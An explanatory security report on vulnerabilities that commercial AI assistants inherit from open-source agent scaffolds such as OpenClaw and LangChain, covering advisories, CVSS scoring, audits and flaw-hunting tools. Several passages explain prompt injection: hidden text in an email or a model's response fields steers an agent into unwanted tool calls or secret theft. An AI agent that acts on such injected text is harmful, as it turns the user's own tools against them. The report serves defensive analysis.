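# Inherited vulnerabilities in commercial AI assistants built on open-source agent scaffolds

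## Agent scaffolds, the assistants built on them, and how flaws are recorded

An agent scaffold, also called an agent framework, is software that lets a language model use tools, keep memory and carry out tasks in several steps. A language model alone takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or save a file. The scaffold connects the model to files, commands, browsers and messaging apps. It also runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model.

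Several large companies now offer assistants built on open-source scaffolds. Microsoft Scout and Tencent's QClaw both use OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025. A company that starts from OpenClaw gets working connections to messaging apps without writing them, but may also inherit any flaws they contain.

### One request, from message to memory

Suppose an OpenClaw user sends the assistant a Telegram message asking it to reply to the accountant's email and file the attachment. The message first reaches the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or server. Each machine has one Gateway, which, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, holds the connections to all the messaging services. The Gateway converts the message into a common format so that the rest of the software can handle Telegram and Slack messages the same way.

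The Gateway then assigns the message to a session, meaning a conversation with its own history, based on where the message came from. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each group chat has its own session and each run of a scheduled job starts a new one, while all direct messages share a single session unless the owner changes the setting. Sharing a session works for one person, but the developers warn that if two people can write to the same assistant, one may see what the other wrote in private. The software also checks at this step whether the sender may use the agent at all, according to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compares OpenClaw with five products that use it.

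Next, the scaffold assembles the text that the model will receive. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this text combines base instructions, instructions for the installed skills, context files and any settings for that run. The context files include notes about the user and facts saved from earlier sessions. The sentence about the accountant is therefore a small part of the text, most of which the user never typed.

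OpenClaw works with models that run on a company's servers or on the user's own machine. At this point the model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Here, the call might name a mail tool and give it a search for the accountant's latest message. The scaffold checks those values against the tool's schema, which describes the fields and types the tool accepts, and then runs the tool. This check catches errors such as a missing file name or a number in the wrong format, but it cannot establish whether the user wanted the action. To prevent unwanted actions, an owner needs other controls, such as a plugin that inspects each call before it runs and can block it.

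The text of the email now goes back to the model, which produces the next tool call. This task would take at least three passes through the loop, to read the email, save the attachment and send the reply. The run ends with a final message to the user on Telegram.

Two kinds of record remain, the session transcript and memory. OpenClaw has kept transcripts in an SQLite database since version 2.0, as Open Source For You reported. Memory consists of ordinary text files in a folder on the machine, and according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software has saved to disk. The agent writes daily notes, and a background process that the developers call "dreaming" moves selected items from those notes into a long-term file, which the scaffold loads at the start of later sessions. A detail from the accountant's email could therefore affect a request made weeks later.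 The developers have guarded against some of this danger by having the dreaming process leave out material that the software has marked as untrusted.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats and defences, divides the same machinery into seven components: the user interface, the gateway, the runtime that coordinates tasks, the reasoning engine, the skill system, the memory system and the "execution nodes" that touch files, terminals and browsers. Its description of memory, with Redis caches and vector databases, fits agents of this type in general better than it fits a standard OpenClaw installation, for which the project's documentation is the safer guide. The division still helps to locate a flaw. Only one of the seven components is the language model, and the other six are conventional software that can contain ordinary programming mistakes.

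### OpenClaw and LangChain

Software developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in Austria and built it largely by prompting AI models. It was first called Clawdbot and Moltbot (Krebs on Security, 2026), and it spread quickly among developers who wanted an assistant with access to their whole digital life. By the time of Wang, Ba and colleagues' survey, it had more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

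In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continuing support. The foundation now exists as an American non-profit with a paid staff. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the foundation's largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, so OpenAI employs the person who directs the project, although it does not own the project.

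The foundation has promised to keep OpenClaw under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The licence provides no warranty. It also does not require a company to publish its changes or tell the project that it uses the code, so outsiders often cannot see how much of OpenClaw a commercial product contains, or which version.

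The version matters because the code changes fast. OpenClaw's developers published 106 releases in 230 days, then paused for nearly seven weeks before releasing OpenClaw 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1. OpenClaw said this release contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, roughly half of all pull requests ever merged into the project. A vendor that copied the code in April 2026 and never updated it is missing roughly half or more of the project's merged changes. Some of those changes fix flaws, and others may have introduced new ones.

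LangChain, which Harrison Chase started in 2022, is the other main example of an open-source scaffold. It is a library, so developers must write their own programs to use its ready-made code for calling models, connecting tools and searching documents. OpenClaw, by contrast, is a complete runtime that a user can install and talk to the same day, with the Gateway, sessions, memory and messaging connections already in place.

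This difference in form affects what a product can inherit from its scaffold. A company that uses LangChain may call only a few of its functions, so a flaw elsewhere in the library may never affect the product. A company that ships OpenClaw whole starts with everything running and has to switch off or replace the parts it does not want.

### Products that use OpenClaw

Some companies package OpenClaw as a desktop application, and some run it on their own servers and sell access. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe five Chinese products. The accounts of Scout and NemoClaw come from Microsoft and the OpenClaw Foundation.

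| Product | Vendor | How it uses OpenClaw | Where it runs | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Scout | Microsoft | Agent for Microsoft 365 that uses OpenClaw technology | User's machine; a separate version runs in the cloud | Limited previews, June 2026 |
| QClaw | Tencent | Desktop client around an OpenClaw core, with control through WeChat and QQ | User's machine | Available, April 2026 |
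| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | OpenClaw as a one-click desktop installation | User's machine | Available, April 2026 |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Managed OpenClaw with the Kimi K2.5 model; can also link to a user's own OpenClaw | Vendor's cloud, or the user's machine when linked | Available, April 2026 |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | One-click cloud deployment of OpenClaw with ready-made tools | Vendor's cloud | Available, April 2026 |
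| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | OpenClaw as an online service for businesses, with links to the office app Feishu | Vendor's cloud | Available, April 2026 |
| NemoClaw | NVIDIA | Installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's Nemotron models and OpenShell runtime | User's own hardware | Available, mid-2026 |

QClaw shows most clearly how the layers fit together. A command typed in WeChat passes through a Tencent gateway to the QClaw client on the user's computer. The client hands it to an OpenClaw Gateway, which distributes the work to the agent runtime, the skills and the browser. Upstream code does the central work, and Tencent has added its own client and message route and a security sandbox around it. QClaw is only partly local, because it acts on the user's own files but receives its instructions through Tencent's servers.

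Moonshot's additions to KimiClaw include a plugin that opens terminal sessions, uploads files and keeps logs, and a filter on the Kimi website that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. A mistake in the plugin would be Moonshot's, and an ordinary OpenClaw installation would not have it.

It is harder to tell how much of OpenClaw is in Scout. Microsoft's announcement says only that Scout is "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology", which could mean anything from the whole runtime to a few components. Scout can read and write local files, run shell scripts, start sub-agents and operate a browser, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026). These abilities are similar to OpenClaw's, but that does not prove shared code. The same article quotes a Reddit user who called the desktop preview "essentially OpenClaw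 on desktop" with connections to Microsoft's data services, and who described the private preview as a separate, cloud-based agent, though this is only one user's impression. Microsoft has also added its own identity and access controls. Scout is meant to handle mundane tasks for office workers, and Semafor listed scheduling meetings, chasing forgotten tasks and ordering lunch among its uses.

Where a product runs determines who can repair it and what a flaw exposes. ArkClaw and MaxClaw run on their vendors' servers, which the vendors can update themselves, but they also have to isolate customers from one another. QClaw and AutoClaw run on users' computers, so a fix has to reach every computer, and a successful attacker may find the user's documents and passwords. Users who host OpenClaw themselves manage more of the infrastructure and security settings, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0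 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

### The vocabulary of flaws

In software, a project that supplies code or a design is upstream of the product that uses it, and that product is downstream of the project. OpenClaw is upstream of QClaw. It is also downstream of other projects, such as Baileys, the library its WhatsApp connection relies on. A product can therefore inherit flaws from more than one level upstream.

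Many important flaws in agents involve a trust boundary, a line in a system where the software must check incoming data or requests before acting on them. The accountant's email crosses such a line when it enters the assistant, because a stranger could have written it. Developers choose where to draw this line. OpenClaw's developers, for instance, place everyone who shares a Gateway inside one trust domain, so a company that gives two rival customers access to the same Gateway cannot rely on OpenClaw to isolate them fully from each other. One way to enforce a boundary is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A command inside it might have access to only one folder on the disk.

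In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. If the accountant's email contained a hidden line addressed to the assistant, the model would receive it in the same input as the user's request and might produce a tool call that the user didn't want. This can happen even if no programmer has made an error.

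Agents also take in material through extensions. A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that gives an agent a new ability. Wang, Ba and colleagues distinguish a skill's metadata, which help the agent find the right skill, from its written instructions and its supporting files, which can include scripts. OpenClaw users share skills through a public repository called ClawHub. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. A developer who writes an MCP server for a database can connect it to any assistant that supports the protocol, including Scout.

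A researcher who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix and then publish an advisory. The advisory describes the vulnerability and lists the versions it affects and the version that fixes it. On GitHub, each advisory has an identifier that begins with GHSA. The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, so that people using different tools can be sure they mean the same flaw.

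Many advisories include a CVSS score, a measure of severity from 0 to 10. Analysts calculate it from properties of the vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack could do. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The base score doesn't account for a particular product's settings, so the same upstream flaw may be more or less severe in an assistant depending on how the vendor has configured it.

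These records identify the software in which someone found the flaw. An advisory for OpenClaw lists OpenClaw versions, but a QClaw user sees a QClaw version number and cannot match the two unless Tencent publishes how they correspond. If QClaw has no advisory, the product may be safe, Tencent may have fixed a flaw without announcing it, or nobody may have looked.

A confirmed flaw in a product may not come from the upstream code. An inherited vulnerability is present because the product contains or depends on upstream code that has it. A recurring flaw is the same kind of mistake in code that someone wrote independently to the same design. An added flaw is in the features or settings that the vendor put on top. Each requires a different repair, often by different people.

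## Inherited code: bundled runtimes and library dependencies

A flaw in OpenClaw or LangChain becomes an inherited vulnerability of a product if the product contains the flawed code, the code is reachable (an attacker can trigger the flaw in the way the product uses the code), and nothing the vendor added blocks the attack. If any of these conditions fails, the flaw does not endanger the product's users, even if the product contains upstream software with a known flaw.

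Software suppliers already use a longer version of this test when customers ask about a newly published vulnerability. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists five reasons a supplier can give for marking a product "not affected". The component may be missing, or it may be present without the flawed code. The product may never run that code, or may run it in a way an attacker cannot influence. Finally, a built-in protection may stop the attack. Docker still uses these reasons for the container images it maintains, according to Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*.

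### Presence, reachability and protection

CISA uses Log4j, a Java logging library with a notorious flaw, as its example of a missing component. A product written in Python and Elixir, with no Java in it, cannot have that flaw. A product can also contain a component without its flaw if upstream developers introduced the flaw after the vendor copied the code.

Reachability is harder to establish. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. CISA counts applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers as unaffected, because they never called the flawed function. CISA also warns suppliers not to assume a single path through a program, since an attacker may be able to change the path. This warning applies especially to agents, because the model chooses the next tool call while the program is running, so a developer cannot read the order of events from the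 source code. A vendor that wants to call a flawed tool unreachable should remove it or switch it off, because the model may call it even if no user is expected to need it.

CISA illustrates protection with the example of EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing. A device with the flaw is unaffected if its own firewall blocks network access to the file-sharing service and the user cannot change that firewall. The protection must stop every known form of the attack, and neither the attacker nor the user may be able to disable it. A sandbox that the owner can turn off and a filter that catches most malicious prompts may both be worth having, but a product that relies on either is still affected.

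A "not affected" notice is only its issuer's claim, and it deals with one known flaw at a time. CISA's guidance excludes attacks that combine several flaws. A supplier's statement that attackers cannot control the flawed code means that they cannot do so without exploiting at least one other vulnerability. Assistant vendors add features to the scaffold, and a mistake in one of those features could let an attacker reach upstream code that the vendor had correctly described as unreachable.

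### What 360 found in OpenClaw and ten derivatives

The broadest audit of products in the OpenClaw family is *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, published in May 2026 by the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of the large Chinese security company Qihoo 360. The institute ran its own AI agent on OpenClaw and ten derivative products. The agent compared each product's components with a database of past vulnerabilities to find upstream flaws that the vendor had left unfixed. It also searched the code of new features for mistakes.

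The institute confirmed 23 vulnerabilities, 4 in OpenClaw itself and 19 in the derivatives. It reported all of them to the developers and submitted them to China's national vulnerability databases. It rated 2 critical, 10 high and 11 medium. Both critical flaws were in a product called CoPaw and let an attacker run commands remotely. Zhipu's AutoClaw had a flaw of the same type, which the institute rated high, and Tencent's QClaw had a "logic flaw" rated medium. Seven of the 19 flaws in derivatives were in Nanobot.

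The researchers also surveyed five typical derivatives and found that they commonly use OpenClaw as the core runtime, with the vendor's own features built around it. Such products almost automatically inherit upstream flaws, and those flaws are probably reachable because the product needs the runtime to work. Some vendors include OpenClaw's core in their installation packages in binary form, so the product ships with any flaws in that copy. In one enterprise product, the researchers found an OpenClaw component with an authentication flaw that upstream had already fixed.

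That product is a clear case of inheritance, but the 19 flaws cannot all be inherited. The audit also covered assistants that developers had written from scratch to OpenClaw's design, and some of these had similar mistakes in their own code. The institute's table lists each flaw's product, type and severity but not its origin, so the total includes inherited, recurring and added flaws in unknown proportions.

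Two of the institute's cases illustrate added flaws. In the first, a vendor let its assistant operate web pages through a relay, a small program on the user's computer that passes commands to the browser. The relay accepted connections without checking who was making them, so a malicious web page could take control of the browser and steal a token that gave access to the user's account. The vendor had meant the relay for local use only, but a web page open in a browser on the same computer can also send requests to local services. The fix is to authenticate every connection to the relay and refuse requests from outside sites.

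In the second case, a different vendor supplied extra skills with its assistant. The email skill saved attachments without checking their file names, so a malicious name could make the assistant write the attachment outside the intended folder and overwrite important programs. The product's search service did not restrict which websites could send it requests, so a malicious page could search the user's files and read the results. The vendor has to clean the file names and restrict the search service to requests from its own software.

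Updating OpenClaw would not fix any of these three mistakes, because the faulty code belongs to the vendors. The upstream runtime can still affect how much damage they do. For example, where a misplaced attachment can end up depends on which folders the assistant is allowed to write to, and the vendor may have inherited that setting from OpenClaw. The institute observed that upstream flaws and faulty new features often coexist in one product and give attackers more complicated routes than OpenClaw alone would.

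The study has other weaknesses as evidence. The institute removed product names from its case descriptions, so a reader cannot match the browser or email case to a row in the table, or check whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. The institute also chose the ten products itself, so the results are a poor basis for estimating how common such flaws are. Its report promotes the AI agent that did the work, praising it in nearly every chapter.

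360 also competes with the companies it audited. Two months before the study, it released Security Claw, an assistant that Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key* describes as a wrapper on OpenClaw. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found a private key in the public installer, and anyone who downloaded the installer could extract it. A server uses a private key to prove its identity, and this key belonged to a certificate that covered every address under one of 360's internet domains.

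DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the leaked key matched the certificate, which was valid from 12 March 2026, and found that 360 had obtained a replacement certificate with a new key on 16 March. The potential harm is less certain. The analysts believed that the domain served Security Claw's cloud services. If so, anyone with the key could have impersonated those services and intercepted users' conversations. According to Coinlive, 360 replied that the domain name pointed only to the user's own machine, that staff had packaged the certificate by mistake and that ordinary users were not affected. DomainTools could not tell whether 360 had used the key in live services.

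By the definitions used here, the leaked key is an added flaw, since there is no reason for OpenClaw to contain 360's private key. The leak shows that a security firm can add a serious flaw to an OpenClaw product within days of releasing it. It does not refute the institute's findings about other companies' products, and Security Claw is not on the institute's list of audited products.

### A flaw in LangChain's core

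The LangChain flaw CVE-2025-68664 is much better documented publicly, from the original mistake to the products that contained it. It concerns serialisation, which converts an object in a program into text that the program can store or send. Deserialisation rebuilds the object from that text. LangChain labels its own objects in the text with a reserved marker. When it loads the text, it rebuilds anything with that marker as a working object and treats the rest as plain data.

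Ordinary data, however, could contain the same marker. According to NVD, the vulnerability database run by the US standards agency NIST, two LangChain functions did not "escape" such data when saving it, meaning that they did not mark it as plain data. On loading, LangChain then treated a user's data as one of its own trusted objects.

Yarden Porat reported the flaw to LangChain on 4 December 2025 and later described it in a post for the security company Cyata (2025). The maintainers acknowledged the report the next day, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) dates the public record to 23 December. LangChain paid Porat a $4,000 bounty; its previous bounties had not exceeded $125. According to Porat, the mistake survived for two and a half years in a heavily examined library partly because it was a missing step, and partly because it was in the code that saves data, while someone looking for this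 type of flaw would normally start with the code that loads it.

An attacker can affect LangChain's saved data without direct access to it. A model's response includes fields besides the visible answer, and prompt injection can influence what they contain. LangChain may save and reload these fields when it streams events, writes logs or stores a conversation. The project's advisory identified 12 such uses of the library, several of them very common.

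The most direct danger was the theft of secrets. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program. Until the fix, LangChain's loading code could read secrets from these variables by default. An attacker could also make LangChain create objects from an approved list, some of which contact a server or access files as soon as they are created. Porat found no way to run arbitrary code through the loading function alone, but found that code could run if the application later used certain loaded objects in a particular way.

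LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, which escape data containing the marker and no longer read secrets from the environment by default. The new default also helps applications with no known exposure, because it limits what an attacker could gain from a similar mistake elsewhere.

Two products with the same copy of LangChain could differ in whether this flaw was reachable. For instance, the first version of LangChain's event-streaming function used the flawed code, but the second did not. A vendor that used only the second version, and none of the other affected features, would have shipped the flawed code without exposing users to it. Cyata advised companies to update rather than rely on a quick review of their own code, because the library's complicated internal connections could hide an affected path. That is good advice for most vendors, because proving that none of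 the 12 uses occurs, directly or through another package, could take longer than installing the update.

LangChain later fixed a related vulnerability, CVE-2026-44843. According to Safety's *CVE-2026-44843*, some of its functions allowed the loading code to rebuild any type of object that LangChain trusted, when a much narrower list would have been safer. The affected features included message history and the same first version of event streaming. The new release also stopped specially prepared data from bypassing the escaping that was central to the December fix. A vendor that had installed only the December update could therefore still be vulnerable.

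OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724*, the advisory for the newer flaw, says that applications are unlikely to expose it if they check each incoming request against a fixed format before passing it to LangChain, for instance by converting everything a user submits to plain text. "Unlikely" does not meet CISA's standard, which requires a product's protection to prevent the attack completely. To claim "not affected", a vendor would need to show that its check covers every way data can enter, including documents and model responses as well as users' messages.

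### From LangChain to Red Hat and IBM

Red Hat found CVE-2025-68664 in its AI assistants. *RHSA-2026:1610* is a critical security update for OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant that answers questions inside the control panel of the OpenShift platform. *RHSA-2026:0406* records a fix for the same flaw in Lightspeed software for Ansible, Red Hat's system for automating computer administration. Aqua Security's list of updated packages includes a separate Ansible Lightspeed chatbot.

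IBM published bulletins for a wider range of software. *LangChain Serialization Injection Vulnerability in dumps()/dumpd()* (IBM, 2026) lists watsonx.data, a data platform, as the affected product. Another bulletin covers two parts of Cloud Pak for Integration, which connects business applications. Rhapsody, an engineering program, had CVE-2025-68665, a similar flaw in LangChain's separate JavaScript code. IBM (2026) fixed this by removing LangChain from Rhapsody altogether.

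| Product | AI assistant? | Flaw | Version with the remedy | Date of bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShift Lightspeed | Yes | CVE-2025-68664 | 1.0.9 | 30 January 2026 |
| Cloud Pak for Integration | No | CVE-2025-68664 | Platform Navigator 16.1.0.20 or 16.1.3.1; Automation Assets 4.3.1 | 25 February 2026 |
| Rhapsody Systems Engineering | No | CVE-2025-68665 | 1.5.5 or 1.6.1 | 16 March 2026 |
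| watsonx.data | No | CVE-2025-68664 | 2.3.1 | 8 April 2026 |

These notices show clearly that the flaw passed from LangChain into commercial products, including at least one assistant in wide business use. They are weaker evidence that attackers could have exploited it there. IBM wrote that the flaw "can affect" watsonx.data, which could mean that the product was in real danger or only that it contained an old library. Vendors have good reason to update without first determining whether the flaw is exploitable, but counting every such bulletin as an exploitable vulnerability will probably produce too high a total.

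IBM wrote in a bulletin for watsonx Orchestrate, its software for building and running AI agents, that the product's watsonx Assistant package "contains a vulnerable version of langchain_core". The flaw, CVE-2025-46059, involves LangChain's tools for Gmail and could allow a malicious email to run code. LangChain disputes it, arguing that the danger came from code that a user had written against the project's security advice. If LangChain is right, a product with this version of the library is vulnerable only if its own developers made the same mistake. IBM's statement establishes that the library is present, but a customer would still need to know what IBM's code does with it to judge whether the product is vulnerable.

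Some notices are more informative. For CVE-2026-41481, a later flaw that could let an attacker make a server contact internal addresses, IBM specified that Watson Speech Services uses LangChain in its "runtime postprocessor", so customers know which part of the product to examine.

A library flaw can affect one of a company's assistants but not another. CVE-2025-6985, another LangChain flaw, could let an attacker read any file available to an application that accepted a certain type of document-formatting instruction. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6985*, the company issued a fix for Ansible Lightspeed in October 2025 but listed OpenShift Lightspeed as "Not affected". The status alone doesn't show whether OpenShift Lightspeed lacked the flawed code, never ran it or had some protection against it. CISA's format has a field for the reason, but suppliers may leave it blank.

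A vendor also has to know that a component is in its software before it can issue a notice about it. IBM's bulletins carry a general warning that the company sometimes discovers packages missing from its inventory of a product and then addresses old vulnerabilities in them. An assistant may therefore have no published LangChain or OpenClaw flaws because its vendor has not yet found the component.

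Red Hat and IBM described the seriousness of CVE-2025-68664 differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* stated that the flaw "allows remote attackers to achieve arbitrary code execution". This is stronger than Porat's finding and fits poorly with Red Hat's own severity rating, which puts the possible damage to data integrity at "low" and the effect on availability at "none". Someone who can run any code on a machine can usually alter its data and shut it down. CISA's assessment, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664*, recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed and described its technical impact as "partial". The evidence supports treating stolen secrets as the main risk and code execution as a possibility in some applications.

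### Why the same flaw scores 9.3 and 8.2

GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, and Red Hat used the same score. NIST added its own score of 8.2 to the NVD on 13 January 2026, and IBM adopted that one. A score of 9.3 is rated critical and 8.2 is rated high, and many companies use these categories to decide which updates to install first.

GitHub and NIST rated the flaw the same on every measure except scope. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over a network, with low complexity and without an account or help from a user. Both rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high and the damage to integrity as low, with no effect on availability. *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines scope as changed if an attack can affect resources beyond those managed by the security authority of the vulnerable component.

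CVSS turns each judgement into a number. The weights come from FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the work of an international association of security teams, and the formulas are in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The ease of the attack, called exploitability, is the product of a constant and four weights, for network access, low complexity, no account and no user involvement:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

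The damage starts from the weights for confidentiality (0.56), integrity (0.22) and availability (0):

Base impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

From here the formula depends on scope. NIST's choice, unchanged scope, multiplies the base impact by 6.42:

Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217

GitHub's choice, changed scope, uses a different formula with a slightly higher result:

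Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

To get the final score, CVSS adds impact to exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if scope has changed, and rounds up to the next tenth.

| | GitHub and Red Hat | NIST and IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact | 4.717 | 4.217 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 8.604 | 8.104 |
| Multiplier | 1.08 | None |
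| Result before rounding | 9.293 | 8.104 |
| Score | 9.3 | 8.2 |

Disagreement about scope is understandable for a library such as LangChain, which runs inside another program and normally has the same permissions. An attacker who reads that program's environment variables has arguably not crossed a security boundary, which makes NIST's answer reasonable. But the variables may contain keys to a database or cloud account that other people manage. An attacker who obtains those keys through LangChain can do harm well outside the library and even outside the assistant, which supports GitHub's answer.

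When a product inherits a flaw, the damage depends on what the vendor has connected to the upstream code. The flaw can do less damage in an assistant that keeps no secrets in its environment than in one that holds the credentials for a company's email. A base score leaves out these differences and assumes what FIRST calls the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people might use the software.

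CVSS allows scores to be adjusted. FIRST's *User Guide* permits several base scores for one vulnerability if it affects several versions or platforms, and customers can calculate a separate "environmental" score for the conditions of their own installation. If only people with an ordinary account can send data to an assistant, the weight for the privileges an attacker needs falls from 0.85 to 0.62 in NIST's calculation, and the score drops from 8.2 to 7.1. With GitHub's scope setting, the weight falls to 0.68 and the score drops from 9.3 to 8.5. Red Hat's published rating for its products is identical to GitHub's rating for the library. IBM's bulletins leave the adjustment to customers, who may not know how the product uses LangChain.

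## Inherited design: rewritten scaffolds and a shared protocol

A company that writes its assistant from scratch doesn't inherit the flaws in OpenClaw's code, but its product may still have the same weaknesses. An assistant that takes orders through a chat app, fetches web pages and saves attachments needs many of the same parts as OpenClaw, and its programmers can make the same mistakes in them.

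Two products can share a flaw because of copied code, which makes the flaw inherited, or because their developers made the same mistake separately, which makes it recurring. They can also share a flaw because both follow a specification, a published set of rules for how programs work together, that itself calls for something risky. This could happen with MCP, where the rules are hard to separate from the code because many developers use the official code that implements them.

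The explanation determines which repairs will work. Once OpenClaw's developers fix a flaw, a vendor that copied the code can install the update. The update won't fix a rewrite, whose developers have to find and correct the mistake themselves and may not know they made it.

### Similar flaws in different AI projects

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeated mistakes in reusable software for training, running and connecting AI models. The researchers work at the University of Hong Kong, Southeast University and Tencent, which makes QClaw. They collected 688 GitHub repositories, 373 of them for building or running agents.

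Many of the newest projects resemble OpenClaw. Developers created 73 of the repositories in February 2026, including 53 for agents. Dong and colleagues judged 36 of those 53 to be similar to OpenClaw and another 9 to be partly similar. These figures may include both projects built from copied OpenClaw code and projects that imitate its design.

The researchers also gathered 251 vulnerabilities that had become public since January 2024. They could compare 232 of them, because the public record included how an attacker could trigger the flaw, and they found four main patterns.

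| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that use up a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Bypassed access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often inside a private network. Unsafe loading is a deserialisation flaw, like the one in LangChain's core, and can let a malicious model file run code on the machine that opens it.

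The four patterns together cover 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities, about a fifth. This shows that mistakes recur across projects, but not that most flaws have a counterpart in another project. All 251 vulnerabilities came from 18 projects, so they are a poor guide to the hundreds of others.

### Searching for counterparts of known flaws

Code that does the same job can look different in two projects. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, for example, both let people continue training an existing model. LLaMA-Factory had a flaw, CVE-2025-53002, that allowed a malicious model file to run code. A malicious file could also run code in ms-swift, which started a separate command to load the file instead of loading it directly as LLaMA-Factory did. A tool that looked for LLaMA-Factory's sequence of function calls would have missed the flaw in ms-swift.

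Dong and colleagues therefore built InfraScope, a system of three AI agents that searches by function. The first agent works out what a known attack depends on and divides a new project into parts by what they do. The second searches the parts that do the same job as the flawed part of the original project, then the parts connected to them. The third tries to confirm each suspected flaw, where possible by running a test in an isolated container.

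The researchers gave InfraScope 8 known vulnerabilities and 20 repositories, including LangChain, AutoGPT and Dify. It reported 31 candidates, 24 of which the researchers judged to be real. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 25 real flaws from the same starting points but raised 39 false alarms. Its model also processed more than seven times as much text, input and output combined.

The mistakes recurred more often than InfraScope detected. The researchers compared three tools and accepted 69 flaws from their combined reports. InfraScope found 24 of these and missed 45, mostly because it had not inspected the relevant code. This was partly because the researchers limited it to three rounds of searching per repository.

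Developers outside the study have confirmed fewer cases. They had acknowledged 11 flaws by the time the paper appeared, and 4 had CVE numbers, including 3 in NVIDIA's training software NeMo. Those totals cover a separate search of OpenClaw as well as the 20 repositories.

Much of this evidence concerns training software, which is quite different from an office assistant. InfraScope's 24 discoveries produced 32 matches, because one new flaw could match several known ones. In 19 of these matches, the known flaw was in training software. NVIDIA develops both projects in 7 of the 19, so copied code or the company's habits may explain the resemblance. In the other 13 matches, the known flaw was in agent software. For instance, a request-forgery flaw in AutoGPT led to 6 matches in AutoGen and Langflow, which people use to build agents. This shows that flaws recur between agent projects, but the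 study has few examples.

Several of InfraScope's seven false alarms were features that worked as intended. The robot simulator IsaacSim includes a notebook that runs any code the user enters, and code execution is an advertised feature of ms-agent. Such a feature becomes a vulnerability only if someone can use it without permission. The dispute over MCP is largely about this distinction.

OpenClaw was slightly less similar to the other agent projects than they were to one another, with an average similarity score of 0.48 compared with 0.53. It also has many parts that do the same job for different services, so the researchers searched for repeated mistakes within OpenClaw itself.

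The researchers started from GHSA-3hcm-ggvf-rch5, which let commands bypass an optional allowlist, and found three related flaws. The first was another way to bypass command approval. The second was that the Discord voice feature did not properly check channels and members against its allowlist. The third let untrusted web pages in the Android app pass instructions to the assistant. InfraScope found the Android flaw only after it had begun searching irrelevant code and the researchers had corrected its map of OpenClaw by hand.

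This matters to vendors that copied OpenClaw, because a fix for one flaw can leave the same mistake in other parts of the code. Dong and colleagues did not test whether assistants written in imitation of OpenClaw share its flaws. Mapping all 20 repositories cost about 63 US cents in model fees. The searches cost more, but developers and attackers can both afford to check an assistant's code whenever a similar project publishes an advisory.

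### Assistants written from scratch

The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute examined several such rewrites during its audit of the OpenClaw family. It accepts that a complete rewrite does not inherit the flaws in OpenClaw's code. However, in two rewrites it found types of flaw that OpenClaw's developers had already fixed in OpenClaw.

One was server-side request forgery. The developers had written a check to stop their assistant from contacting private addresses, but it did not recognise every form such an address can take. Several OpenClaw advisories, including GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77, describe the same gap. Such a check needs to convert each address to a standard form before deciding whether to allow it.

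The other was path traversal, in which a file name leads a program outside the folder it is supposed to work in. The assistant accepted attachments from the office app Feishu without cleaning their names, so an attacker could place files elsewhere on the computer. OpenClaw had a similar mistake in GHSA-f6pf-4gjx-c94r, but there it let an attacker read files. Because the harm was different, OpenClaw's severity score would be a poor guide to how severe the flaw is in the rewrite.

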